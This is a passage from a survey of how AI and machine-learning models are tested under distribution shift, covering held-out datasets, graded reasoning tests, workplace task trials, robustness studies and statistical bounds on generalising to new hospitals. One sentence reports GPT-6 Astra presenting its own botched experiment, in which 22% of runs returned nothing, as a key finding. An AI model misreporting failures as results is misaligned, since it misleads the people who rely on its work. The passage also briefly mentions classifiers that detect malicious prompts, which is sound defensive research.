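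Seven standard remedies changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Standard remedies also had little effect on WILDS and DomainBed. The worst result came from deleting the directions in Llama's features that best identified the source. Deleting the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the features that identify a source seem to overlap with those that help detect malice.

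Results for one language model also did not carry over to another. When Fomin left InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions in the output of software tools, out of the training data, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent prompts, while one built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The held-out prompts are new to the classifier, but Llama may have trained on some of them because all the datasets are public. Fomin's test therefore supports claims about classifiers trained on such collections, but not about how Llama itself handles unfamiliar text. How well the test predicts performance in use depends on the choice of datasets. If they were all made in similar ways, leaving one out is too easy a test.

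### Increasing the distance from the training problems

Holding out a dataset gives a single result for that dataset, which doesn't show how performance changes as the shift grows. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a graded test for language models given extra training in reasoning.

Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training problems and another on its test problems, then tested both on the test problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 68.8% before this training and 74.0% after training on either set. Training on the test problems also brought almost no advantage on three other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues conclude that doing well on unseen problems is no longer enough to show that a model generalises.

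Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened skills the model already had instead of storing answers, an explanation their results support at least as well. When they trained the same model to imitate written answers instead, it scored 64.2% after training on MATH's test problems and 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems. The test set was the same, so the lack of a gap under reinforcement learning must be due in large part to the training method. Even the copy trained on the test problems with reinforcement learning got a quarter of them wrong.

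The graded test has five steps:

1. Collect 44,785 reasoning problems and convert each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a model that gives texts of similar meaning similar numbers.
2. Sort the embeddings into three clusters.
3. Train on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster.
4. Rank the other 42,785 problems by their distance from the centre of those 2,000, and divide them into five equal bins.
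5. Draw 80 problems from each bin, and compare accuracy on them before and after the training.

The distance between two embeddings u and v is 1 − u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 0 when they point in the same direction. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Model | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
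| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline across the five bins is the better evidence, because five unrelated numbers would fall in order only once in 120 times. Both models showed the decline, though they took the same test, so their results are not independent. Chen and colleagues stress the reversal in the farthest bin, where training left both models worse than before, but this is the weakest part of the result. Each bin has 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. If training changed the outcome on one problem in ten, chance in the selection of problems would typically move a bin's result by about 3.5 points.

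It is harder to tell whether the decline is due to novelty. Embeddings capture subject and wording better than the reasoning a problem requires. A question about the speed of a train may lie far from one about the flow of a pump, though the same division solves both. Conversely, "In how many ways can eight rooks stand on a chessboard without attacking each other?" probably has almost the same embedding as the same question about queens, but the rook answer is a short multiplication, 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320, while finding the queen answer, 92, takes a search.

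The bins may also differ in difficulty, which would affect how much any training could help. They may differ in subject too, because Chen and colleagues describe the pool as mathematics problems in one place but elsewhere say it comes from benchmarks that include medical exams. Training a second model on 2,000 problems from across the pool would help separate these explanations. If its gains also shrank from bin to bin, distance from the training problems would not be the cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different embedding could change the boundaries between bins.

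The distances also don't account for what Qwen learned before the experiment, so a problem in the farthest bin may closely resemble thousands in its pretraining data. The test therefore measures how far the benefits of narrow extra training spread. This is useful to a developer who wants to specialise a model, but it doesn't show how the model would handle problems unlike anything it has trained on.

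Chen and colleagues also used an AI model to sort problems into five levels of difficulty. The smaller Qwen model averaged 69.0% over all levels before training, 72.0% after training on the easiest level and 78.5% after training on the hardest. Training on the easiest level raised its accuracy on the hardest from 22.5% to 32.5%, although Chen and colleagues say that models trained on easy problems fail to generalise to harder ones. All these gains may be inflated, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep by its score on the same test.

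### Tasks from recent work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

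Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that an earlier round in October had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), people grade the work against a rubric of items on which Epoch would judge an employee, and the score is the share of items met. Only a score of 100% means that a model could take over the task. The October leaders, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. The items they missed may be the hardest, so this score does not mean that they did 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them so little room to answer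 that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

Leading the index therefore does not mean that a model can do a particular employer's work. An index can also hide differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that in the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index but three points behind on software engineering.

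Comparisons between models on so few tasks are also rough. October had 11 tasks, so if one model fully solved a task that another failed entirely, that task alone would shift the difference between their averages by about nine points.

GPT-6.2 Astra also seems to be uneven across fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, though they consider it weak at software engineering. A company choosing between models would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from an overall ranking.

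Testing models on recent work makes it unlikely that they have memorised the answers, but they may still be very familiar with the kind of task. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Low scores may therefore reflect difficulty more than distribution shift. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an earlier trial with three tasks, supports this. One task was to rebuild an interactive website that Epoch had already published. Anthropic's Claude Code had access to the original but still produced a version with inaccurate results and missing features.

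Comparing an old task with a new one of the same kind helps separate the effects of familiarity and difficulty. Epoch did this with Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy card game, and its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, but the win rates of top human players, an estimated 85% in the original and 95% in the sequel, allow a rough correction. Astra won about a fifth as often as these players in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel. We would expect the opposite if its skill came mainly from memorised advice about the original. However, the two games have much in common, so this is a modest shift.

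### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from problems that had no known solution. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists have affirmed an OpenAI model's computer-checked proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. That model has also helped solve long-open mathematical problems.

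Language models do more than reproduce their training data, since they have produced proofs that nobody had written before. These results are compatible with the weaker claim that models combine methods they learned in training, but this would not distinguish them from mathematicians, who also build new proofs largely from known methods. Nobody can measure how much the new proofs differ from the training data while that data is secret.

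Older and smaller models often fell back on what they had memorised. Chen and colleagues rewrote MATH problems so that an invented rule replaced a real one, for example by requiring addition before multiplication. The larger Qwen model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the altered ones. It therefore still applied the invented rule correctly in two-fifths of the problems, and people who checked a sample judged about 5% of the altered problems unsolvable. Chen and colleagues go too far in calling the result definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning.

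The new proofs support a claim about what models can do, but not about how often they succeed. People report the problems that a model solved and seldom the ones it failed to solve. Mathematics also allows many attempts when a computer can check each one. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model with a one-in-a-thousand success rate has a 99.3% chance of producing at least one proof in 5,000 attempts, and the checker picks it out from the failures. In Epoch's test, a model gets one attempt and a person has to judge the result. So the same model could solve a famous open problem and still be unreliable at office work, even if both tasks were equally unfamiliar.

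Research on AI itself lies between these two cases, since models can run experiments and measure the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time. The comparison covers only one technique, so models might come much closer to matching others.

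## How the cases compare, and the argument for broader coverage

Wider testing usually showed that the original result held for the data researchers had tested, but not for other data to which they or their readers had extended it. The table compares the nine cases. Two cases take two rows each because they cover unrelated kinds of data (tabular data and materials in one, speech and robots in the other).

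| Data | Task | Shift | Claim first made | After wider testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Name the object | New photographs, video frames, renditions | Robustness techniques do little against natural shifts | Narrowed: one technique helped with renditions |
| Damaged photographs | Name the object | Blur, noise and other artificial damage | A high score shows that a model copes with unfamiliar damage | Narrowed: only if its training data lacked such damage |
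| Ten datasets, including slides, satellite images and text | Mostly classification | New hospitals, countries, users | Methods designed for shift rarely beat ERM | Held: with unlabelled data added, they clearly beat it on two of eight datasets |
| Video with sound | Recognise actions | New kitchens, new kinds of actor | The MBCD method consistently beats its rivals | Reversed: last of nine on motor faults |
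| Chest X-rays | Detect any abnormality | New institution | Models with better ID accuracy do better OOD | Reversed on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays |
| Tables of records | Yes-or-no predictions | New places, groups, years | ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy | Narrowed: a poor guide under strong concept shift |
| Materials | Predict energy | More elements than in training | Large networks can handle unfamiliar materials | Narrowed: most test materials resembled the training data |
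| Speech | Transcribe | New speakers and recording conditions | Recognisers match people | Narrowed: on clearly read audiobooks |
| Simulated robots | Move household objects | New positions, cameras, instructions | Models succeed over 90% of the time | Narrowed: when the scene hardly changes |
| Pairs of sentences | Decide whether one implies the other | New genres, misleading wording | A good score on one shifted test shows generalisation | Narrowed: the same model can be at chance on another |
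| Chatbot prompts | Detect malicious requests | New source of prompts | Detection is almost perfect | Narrowed: to sources present in training |

Eight of the eleven claims narrowed, two reversed and one held. In one reversal, MBCD fell from first place to last when researchers changed both the data and the task. In the other, Salaudeen and colleagues reversed the X-ray result by looking at part of the same test set. The claim that held is a negative one, and it has an exception, since image changes designed around differences in staining helped a great deal on hospital slides.

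These counts are a poor guide to how often robustness claims fail in general. Researchers have more reason to run a wider test when they already doubt a claim, and a test that overturns a claim is easier to publish.

### The argument and its weak point

The argument for broader coverage is that a model in use will meet many shifts, and robustness to one need not carry over to another, so results on a few shifts cannot support a general claim. Boglioni and colleagues argue this about language models. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* turns the conclusion into a rule that testers should cover the relevant combinations of shifts, in different degrees where possible, and limit their claims to the conditions tested.

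The second premise is hard to dispute. Even a single change of location can bring several shifts. For example, a new camera trap may have both an unfamiliar background and a different mix of animals.

The first premise, that robustness to one shift need not carry over to another, is true but weak, because a single counterexample is enough to establish it. If robustness usually carried over, tests on a few shifts would still be good evidence about robustness to others. The argument therefore depends on how often robustness carries over, and between which shifts.

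### Does robustness carry over?

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. They describe each image x by a list of attributes y, such as shape and colour, one of which is the label. The two distributions are then

p_train(x, y) = p(x | y) p_train(y)

p_test(x, y) = p(x | y) p_test(y).

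Only the frequency of each combination of attributes changes between training and test. If the task is to name a shape, for example, Wiles and colleagues could make colour a misleading clue to the shape in the training data, make red shapes rare, or leave them out. In the test data, every combination was equally common.

No method was always best. CycleGAN, which creates extra training images by changing an attribute, did best against misleading clues, and pretraining on ImageNet did best when some attributes were rare. Pretraining was also among the best methods for attributes missing from training, but not on slides from new hospitals or photographs from new camera traps. Results also depended on the task. On a set of simple coloured shapes, every method was perfect at naming the colour of unseen shapes, but not at naming shapes in unseen colours.

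Contrary to DomainBed, Wiles and colleagues conclude that some methods offer large gains over ERM. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as ERM. Wiles and colleagues treat pretraining and altered training images as methods to compare with a plain network, while DomainBed's ERM baseline generally included both. They also chose models using validation data that mostly matched the test distribution, which is close to DomainBed's oracle selection.

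Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, studied models more than methods. They fine-tuned over 31,000 pretrained networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD image datasets. Accuracy on the line appeared in only some pairs. In others, models with nearly identical ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, every model failed on the OOD data, or the two accuracies had no clear relation. Higher ID accuracy never went with systematically lower OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues later found subsets of some of these datasets where it did, but Wenzel and colleagues looked only at whole test sets.

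They also tested directly whether robustness to one shift carries over to others. For each pair, they averaged a model's accuracy on the other OOD datasets for the same task and checked how well this average predicted its accuracy on the remaining one. The average was a better predictor than ID accuracy, and it still improved the prediction after they controlled for ID accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little. On average, then, robustness carried over from one natural shift to another within a task. Boglioni and colleagues found no such pattern in language inference, but several of their models had hardly learned the task.

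### A slightly stronger shift

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, tested whether robustness carries over between degrees of the same shift. They added noise to handwritten digits at ten levels, trained models on clean digits and the mildest level, and picked the models that did best at level 4. The table gives those models' percentage accuracy for three of the training methods. Spectral Decoupling discourages a network from relying on a few dominant features.

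| Method | Small network, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | ResNet-50, level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Spectral Decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |

With the small network, ERM's accuracy fell 30 points when the noise increased by one level from level 4. A tester who stopped at level 4 would have badly overestimated its accuracy under slightly noisier conditions. Choosing models by their level 4 scores exaggerates the drop a little, because some of them scored well there by chance.

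The ranking of methods was much steadier than their accuracy as severity increased. Li and colleagues list nine methods, which form 36 pairs. Going from level 4 to level 5 changed the order of only two pairs with the small network and three with ResNet-50, while switching networks at level 4 changed the order of 25. Some of these averages are uncertain by ten points or more, but the choice of network clearly mattered more to the ranking than one step in severity.

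Training on a strong shift did not always make models robust to milder ones. Training on very noisy digits helped at every lower level of noise, but training on strongly rotated digits did not guarantee good results on slightly rotated ones and could reduce accuracy on them. Li and colleagues darkened small colour photographs, and training on the darkest level lowered accuracy even on the originals.

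Pretrained models also had sharp weaknesses. On clean digits, a classifier built on CLIP's features did as well as a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest level of noise it fell more than 40 points behind. Li and colleagues suspect that such noise is rare in CLIP's training data. They kept CLIP's features fixed and trained only a final layer, so this is a weakness of one way of using CLIP. Adapting the model to mild noise reduced the weakness.

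### The evidence that gains do carry over

The main opposing evidence comes from Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They used the same three shifts as Wiles and colleagues, separately and in combination, and trained over 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one.

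This is compatible with the finding that no method is always best, because pretraining can help under nearly every shift while another method helps more under some of them. The two studies also share several datasets, so they are not independent.

The carry-over that Jeon and colleagues found is mostly between shifts they had built within the same five image collections. They also tested three WILDS datasets, which contain real shifts. For networks trained from scratch, four standard ways of altering training images raised average accuracy on the five collections from 62.4% to 69.8%, but lowered it on the WILDS datasets from 53.9% to 51.2%. For pretrained networks, the same techniques raised accuracy by about 2 points on the five collections and 7 points on the WILDS datasets. Gains on controlled shifts therefore carried over to real ones only when the networks were pretrained.

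The gap between the two groups of datasets was even larger for general-purpose models such as CLIP and GPT-4o. Without further training, seven of them averaged 82.3% on the controlled datasets and 32.2% on the WILDS ones. This is partly because some WILDS tasks have far more classes, which makes them harder. Newer models would probably do better on both groups.

The first premise therefore needs qualifying. Robustness often carries over between natural shifts when the data and task stay the same, so good results at several hospitals are some evidence that a model will do well at the next one. Robustness carries over less reliably from artificial shifts to natural ones or from one task to another, and accuracy under a mild shift can predict accuracy under a stronger one poorly. A few tests can support a prediction about similar cases, but not a general claim about robustness.

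### Cost

Broad studies take a lot of computing. Dong and colleagues trained thousands of networks for MMDG-Bench, and the studies by Wiles and by Jeon each used more than ten times as many. But many of these networks were trained to try different settings and random seeds, and a tester can use the same amount of computing differently.

Suppose that a method's gain over ERM varies between datasets with a standard deviation τ, and between runs on one dataset with a standard deviation σ. The average gain over D datasets with R runs each has a standard error of

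√(τ²/D + σ²/(DR)).

MBCD's gains on the four tests in MMDG-Bench suggest a τ of about 3.5 points, and the spread between seeds suggests a σ of about 2. With 20 runs in total, the standard error is 2.5 points for two datasets with ten runs each, and 1.2 points for ten datasets with two runs each. More runs on the same two datasets would never bring the error below 2.5 points, because they don't reduce the error that comes from variation between datasets. The formula assumes that the datasets are a fair sample of those the claim is about, which researchers can seldom show.

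*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) repeated each test with five seeds, and states that the resulting statistics show consistency on its own datasets but not that the findings generalise to others.

The formula leaves out the cost of collecting data, which can be far higher than the cost of computing. Another language dataset may be free to download, but adding another hospital requires slides, permissions and pathologists, so the objection from cost remains strong for shifts that need this kind of data collection.

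### Averages and causes

A second objection is that a score averaged over many datasets can hide failures. Testers can avoid this by publishing the result for each dataset and group, and wider testing then gives them more chances to detect a failure. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes checking whether a benchmark's overall score is representative of its parts.

Breaking results down by patient group can make a model seem to do worse for one group only because that group has more of the conditions that are hard for the model. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with this by giving every demographic group the same mix of X-ray findings and labels. It also repeats its main result on a second collection, in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, because labels taken from written reports can be wrong. This second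 dataset makes the paper's narrow finding more trustworthy but doesn't show that it applies more widely.

The best objection to broader coverage is that controlled tests better explain why accuracy drops. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) builds such a test from ImageNet by grouping its categories into broader classes. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers, then be tested on Dalmatians. The training and test images come from the same collection, so differences in how people gathered the photographs cannot explain a drop. Models' accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people did almost as well as before. Retraining the last layer on the new categories recovered only part of the loss, which suggests that the features the network had learned also contributed to it.

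A broad collection of natural shifts could not have isolated this. But Santurkar and colleagues do not present their test as a substitute for others, and write that no single benchmark can be comprehensive. The studies by Wiles and by Jeon show that controlled tests can also be broad. The two approaches work best when a wide set of natural tests is used first to find a failure, and a controlled test is then used to explain it.

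### Predicting accuracy without labels

Labels are often the expensive part of a new test, so some researchers try to predict a model's OOD accuracy from unlabelled data. One method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses labelled ID data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of ID examples above it equals the model's accuracy on them. The predicted OOD accuracy is the share of unlabelled OOD examples above the same threshold. For example, if a model classifies 90% of ID images correctly and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of ID images, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 60% of the new images, ATC predicts an accuracy of 60%. Another method bases its prediction on how often different models agree on the new data.

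*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between predicted and true performance across models. The last column shows how many of the ten methods had a correlation above 0.7.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement between models | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
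| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert X-rays, ill women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies had relied mostly on artificial corruptions, where most of these methods do well. Wider testing showed that their claims held in fewer cases than the studies had suggested, as it had for claims about robustness.

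The methods did worst on three tests of subpopulation shift, including CheXpert, where the test set contains only the group on which models usually do worst. Yu and colleagues suggest that a spurious correlation makes models confidently wrong about such groups, so confidence stops being informative. In support, they found that the methods worked much better on groups formed by category, without a strong spurious correlation. The evidence is limited because each of the three tests used only 30 models and one had just 180 test images.

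Even a perfect rank correlation would identify only the best model, which may still be too inaccurate to use. Unlabelled data alone cannot reveal concept shift. Such predictions can help a developer decide which new source to label first, but they are least reliable for failures that don't show up in averages.

### What to add first

When the claim is about a training method, the evidence favours adding tasks first, because methods' rankings changed most between tasks, as MBCD's did. Zhan and colleagues point out that earlier work on combined inputs had tested only action recognition, and testing in more kitchens would not have exposed the problem.

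A new task usually comes with a new type of data, as it did with kitchen videos and motor vibrations, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The coloured shapes show that changing the task alone can make a difference. There is less evidence about data type, because the studies by Wiles, Wenzel, Li and Jeon used only images.

A developer with one fixed task would learn more from other kinds of shift. The best first addition is labelled data from another real source, which was the best predictor Wenzel and colleagues found. The second is a test in which a misleading association stops holding, because Jeon and colleagues found this the hardest of their three shifts, and models can fail it without any drop in confidence. For robots, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working, which a test with a fixed scene cannot cover.

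If the aim is to rank methods, severity can usually be tested after a second type of network, because the choice of network changed the ranking so much on noisy digits. A developer who needs to know when a model stops being usable should test severity much earlier, and adding levels takes almost no effort when the shifts are artificial.

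## Which claims about generalisation a benchmark result supports

A generalisation claim extends a benchmark result to cases that nobody has tested. The table orders five such claims by how far they extend beyond the tested cases, using the example of a classifier that identifies tumours on tissue slides.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the tested domains | It will do as well on other slides from the same hospitals | A random sample of slides from patients who are not in the training data |
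| New domains of the same kind | It will do well at most other hospitals in the country | Results from many hospitals drawn at random |
| Other shifts in the same task | It will cope with a new scanner | A test of that shift, or knowledge of what changes and what stays the same |
| Other tasks or types of data | Its training method will also help with speech | Tests on varied tasks, and a reason to expect the untested ones to be similar |
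| Robustness in general | It is robust | No evidence would be enough |

The order is approximate, because a new hospital can differ more from the tested ones than a new scanner does.

### New cases from the tested domains

If a model has accuracy p on n independent cases, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

which is 1.9 points for 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases. A thousand squares cut from ten slides are not independent, so their true margin is wider. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, recommends holding out the same unit that the claim is about. A claim about new offices needs whole offices kept out of training, and a claim about next year needs a later period kept out.

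A result on a random split supports only the narrowest claim about generalisation, that the model will perform similarly on new data from the same sources. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that looked for hip fractures in X-rays from several sites. Its AUC was 0.78 on a random split. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, gender, weight for height, recent falls and pain, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The 0.78 is a fair estimate for more X-rays from the same sites, with the same scanners and habits, but a poor guide to performance at a hospital where these differ.

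### How many domains are enough

Statisticians treat predicting for a new case in a known group and predicting for a new group as separate problems, as *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) recounts. Any claim about new groups requires an assumption about where groups come from. *Learn to Expect the Unexpected* (2020) assumes that domains are random draws from a larger population, such as the US states.

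Suppose that hospitals are random draws and that a model fails at a share p of them, where failing means missing a target that the tester set in advance, such as 85% accuracy. The probability that the model passes at all k tested hospitals is (1 − p)ᵏ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If the true failure rate were any higher, k passes out of k would happen less than one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. In the table, hospitals take the place of patients.

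| Hospitals tested, all passed | Upper bound on failure rate at new hospitals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

A model that succeeds at one hospital could still fail at most others. If it succeeds at all k hospitals tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate across hospitals is about 3/k for large k, so halving the bound takes about twice as many hospitals. A single failure raises the bound a lot, and nine successes out of ten leave it at 39%.

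Testing on more images from each hospital does not change the bound for other hospitals. A million images from one hospital would settle whether the model passes there, but the bound would still be 95%. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) similarly separates the number of domains a learner needs in training from the number of data points.

Psychologists have a similar problem when they show people words or pictures and want to draw conclusions about words or pictures in general. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that adding participants makes the problem worse if the analysis ignores variation between the pictures. A difference specific to the chosen pictures becomes more statistically significant as participants are added, and the false positive rate can approach 100%.

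Many tests of generalisation to new domains use very few domains. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* tested a model for predicting deaths by leaving out one hospital at a time. The AUC was only slightly lower on the left-out hospitals (0.753) than on the data used to fit the model (0.769). But there were only four hospitals, and even if a model passed at all four, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at new hospitals would be 53%.

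Counting passes ignores how far each domain is from the target. If the scores vary between domains with a standard deviation τ, and their average has a standard error SE, an approximate 95% range for the score in a new domain is

average ± 2√(τ² + SE²).

Testing more domains reduces SE but not τ. The formula assumes the scores are roughly normally distributed, and the multiplier of 2 should be larger when there are few domains.

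In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) used results from 364 British general practices to examine QRISK2, which predicts cardiovascular disease. The average AUC was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.826 to 0.833), but the range for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88. Reporting only the first interval would make QRISK2's performance in a new practice look far more predictable than it is.

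The difference was larger for a model that diagnoses blood clots in deep veins. Over 12 studies, the average ratio of predicted to actual clots was 1.02, which is almost perfect. But in a new population the ratio could be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.72, so the model might predict as few as 38 or as many as 272 clots for every 100 that occur.

### When the domains are not a random sample

These calculations fail if the tester picks the domains by hand. For example, a model might pass at all 30 of a country's teaching hospitals and fail at half of its 70 smaller ones, a failure rate of 35%. A tester who approaches ten teaching hospitals, because they have digital slides and research staff, will see ten passes and calculate an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. If the ten hospitals were drawn at random, the model would pass at all ten only about 1% of the time.

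Selective reporting also biases estimates of how well a model generalises. If a model fails at half of all hospitals, a team that tests it at four has a 94% chance of finding at least one where it passes. Van Calster and colleagues warn that journals encourage selective reporting when they require every new model to come with one external test. WILDS chose datasets for their large drops in performance, which biases the estimate in the other direction.

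Domains can also be too closely related. If staining causes the failures, ten hospitals that send their slides to the same laboratory are closer to one domain than to ten.

Even a random sample of hospitals comes from one period. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues report its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its ability to rank patients by risk showed no steady decline, so a claim about how well it ranked patients would have held for the decade, while a claim about how large their risks were would have become steadily less accurate.

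Random sampling is practical where a list of domains exists. QRISK2's developers, for example, used 355 general practices selected at random. Without such a list, a tester can at least state which hospitals took part and why, so that others can judge how much their own hospitals differ.

### When the differences are known

The tester has to try a new scanner or know enough about it to calculate its effect, because the scanner is not a random draw from any population. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when such a calculation is possible. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, places or times other than those studied. Pearl and Bareinboim call the transfer of a causal result to a new population "transportability".

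Their main example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that doctors want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means that everyone gets treatment x, z is the age group and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment works for 30% of younger people and 60% of older people. If older people make up 25% of Los Angeles and 50% of New York, it will work for 37.5% of people in Los Angeles and 45% in New York.

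The arithmetic is the same as in importance weighting, but Pearl and Bareinboim add a way to tell when it is valid. Suppose the trial recorded language skill instead of age, and language skill is correlated with age but has no effect on the outcome. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. If they are the same age but learn the language earlier, the result applies unchanged and adjusting it would introduce an error. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so we can't tell whether to adjust without knowing what caused the difference in language skill.

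Pearl and Bareinboim record this knowledge in a "selection diagram", which shows which variables affect which others and marks each variable whose causes may work differently in the two cities. Leaving a variable unmarked means assuming that its causes work the same way in both. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure for deciding from the diagram whether a result can transfer. If every variable is marked, the trial in one city provides no information about the other.

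The same reasoning applies to a model's accuracy. Suppose a tumour classifier is right on 90% of pale slides and 70% of dark ones. If 20% of the test slides are dark, it scores 86%. At a new laboratory, 60% of slides are dark. If they are dark because more patients there have dense tumours, which the classifier gets wrong more often, its accuracy should be about 78%. If they are dark because the laboratory uses more dye, and dye doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, it should stay at 86%.

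Staff at the laboratory may know why the slides are dark. A tester can check whether dye makes a difference, for instance by having several laboratories stain sections of the same tissue, as Chai and colleagues did. Knowing the differences reduces the testing needed, but the assumptions still need evidence.

### Rival explanations of a good score

Claims about other tasks rarely rest on either a random sample or a causal diagram. Reynolds connects such claims to a problem the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain date and green, or not examined before then and blue. Until that date, every examined emerald is grue as well as green, but an emerald first examined later would be green if all emeralds are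 green and blue if all emeralds are grue. The observations alone cannot show which description to extend to later emeralds.

A model could score highly on the robot benchmark LIBERO either by picking up the object named in the instruction or by reaching for the place where the object was in training. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, but tests that moved the object or named a different one did.

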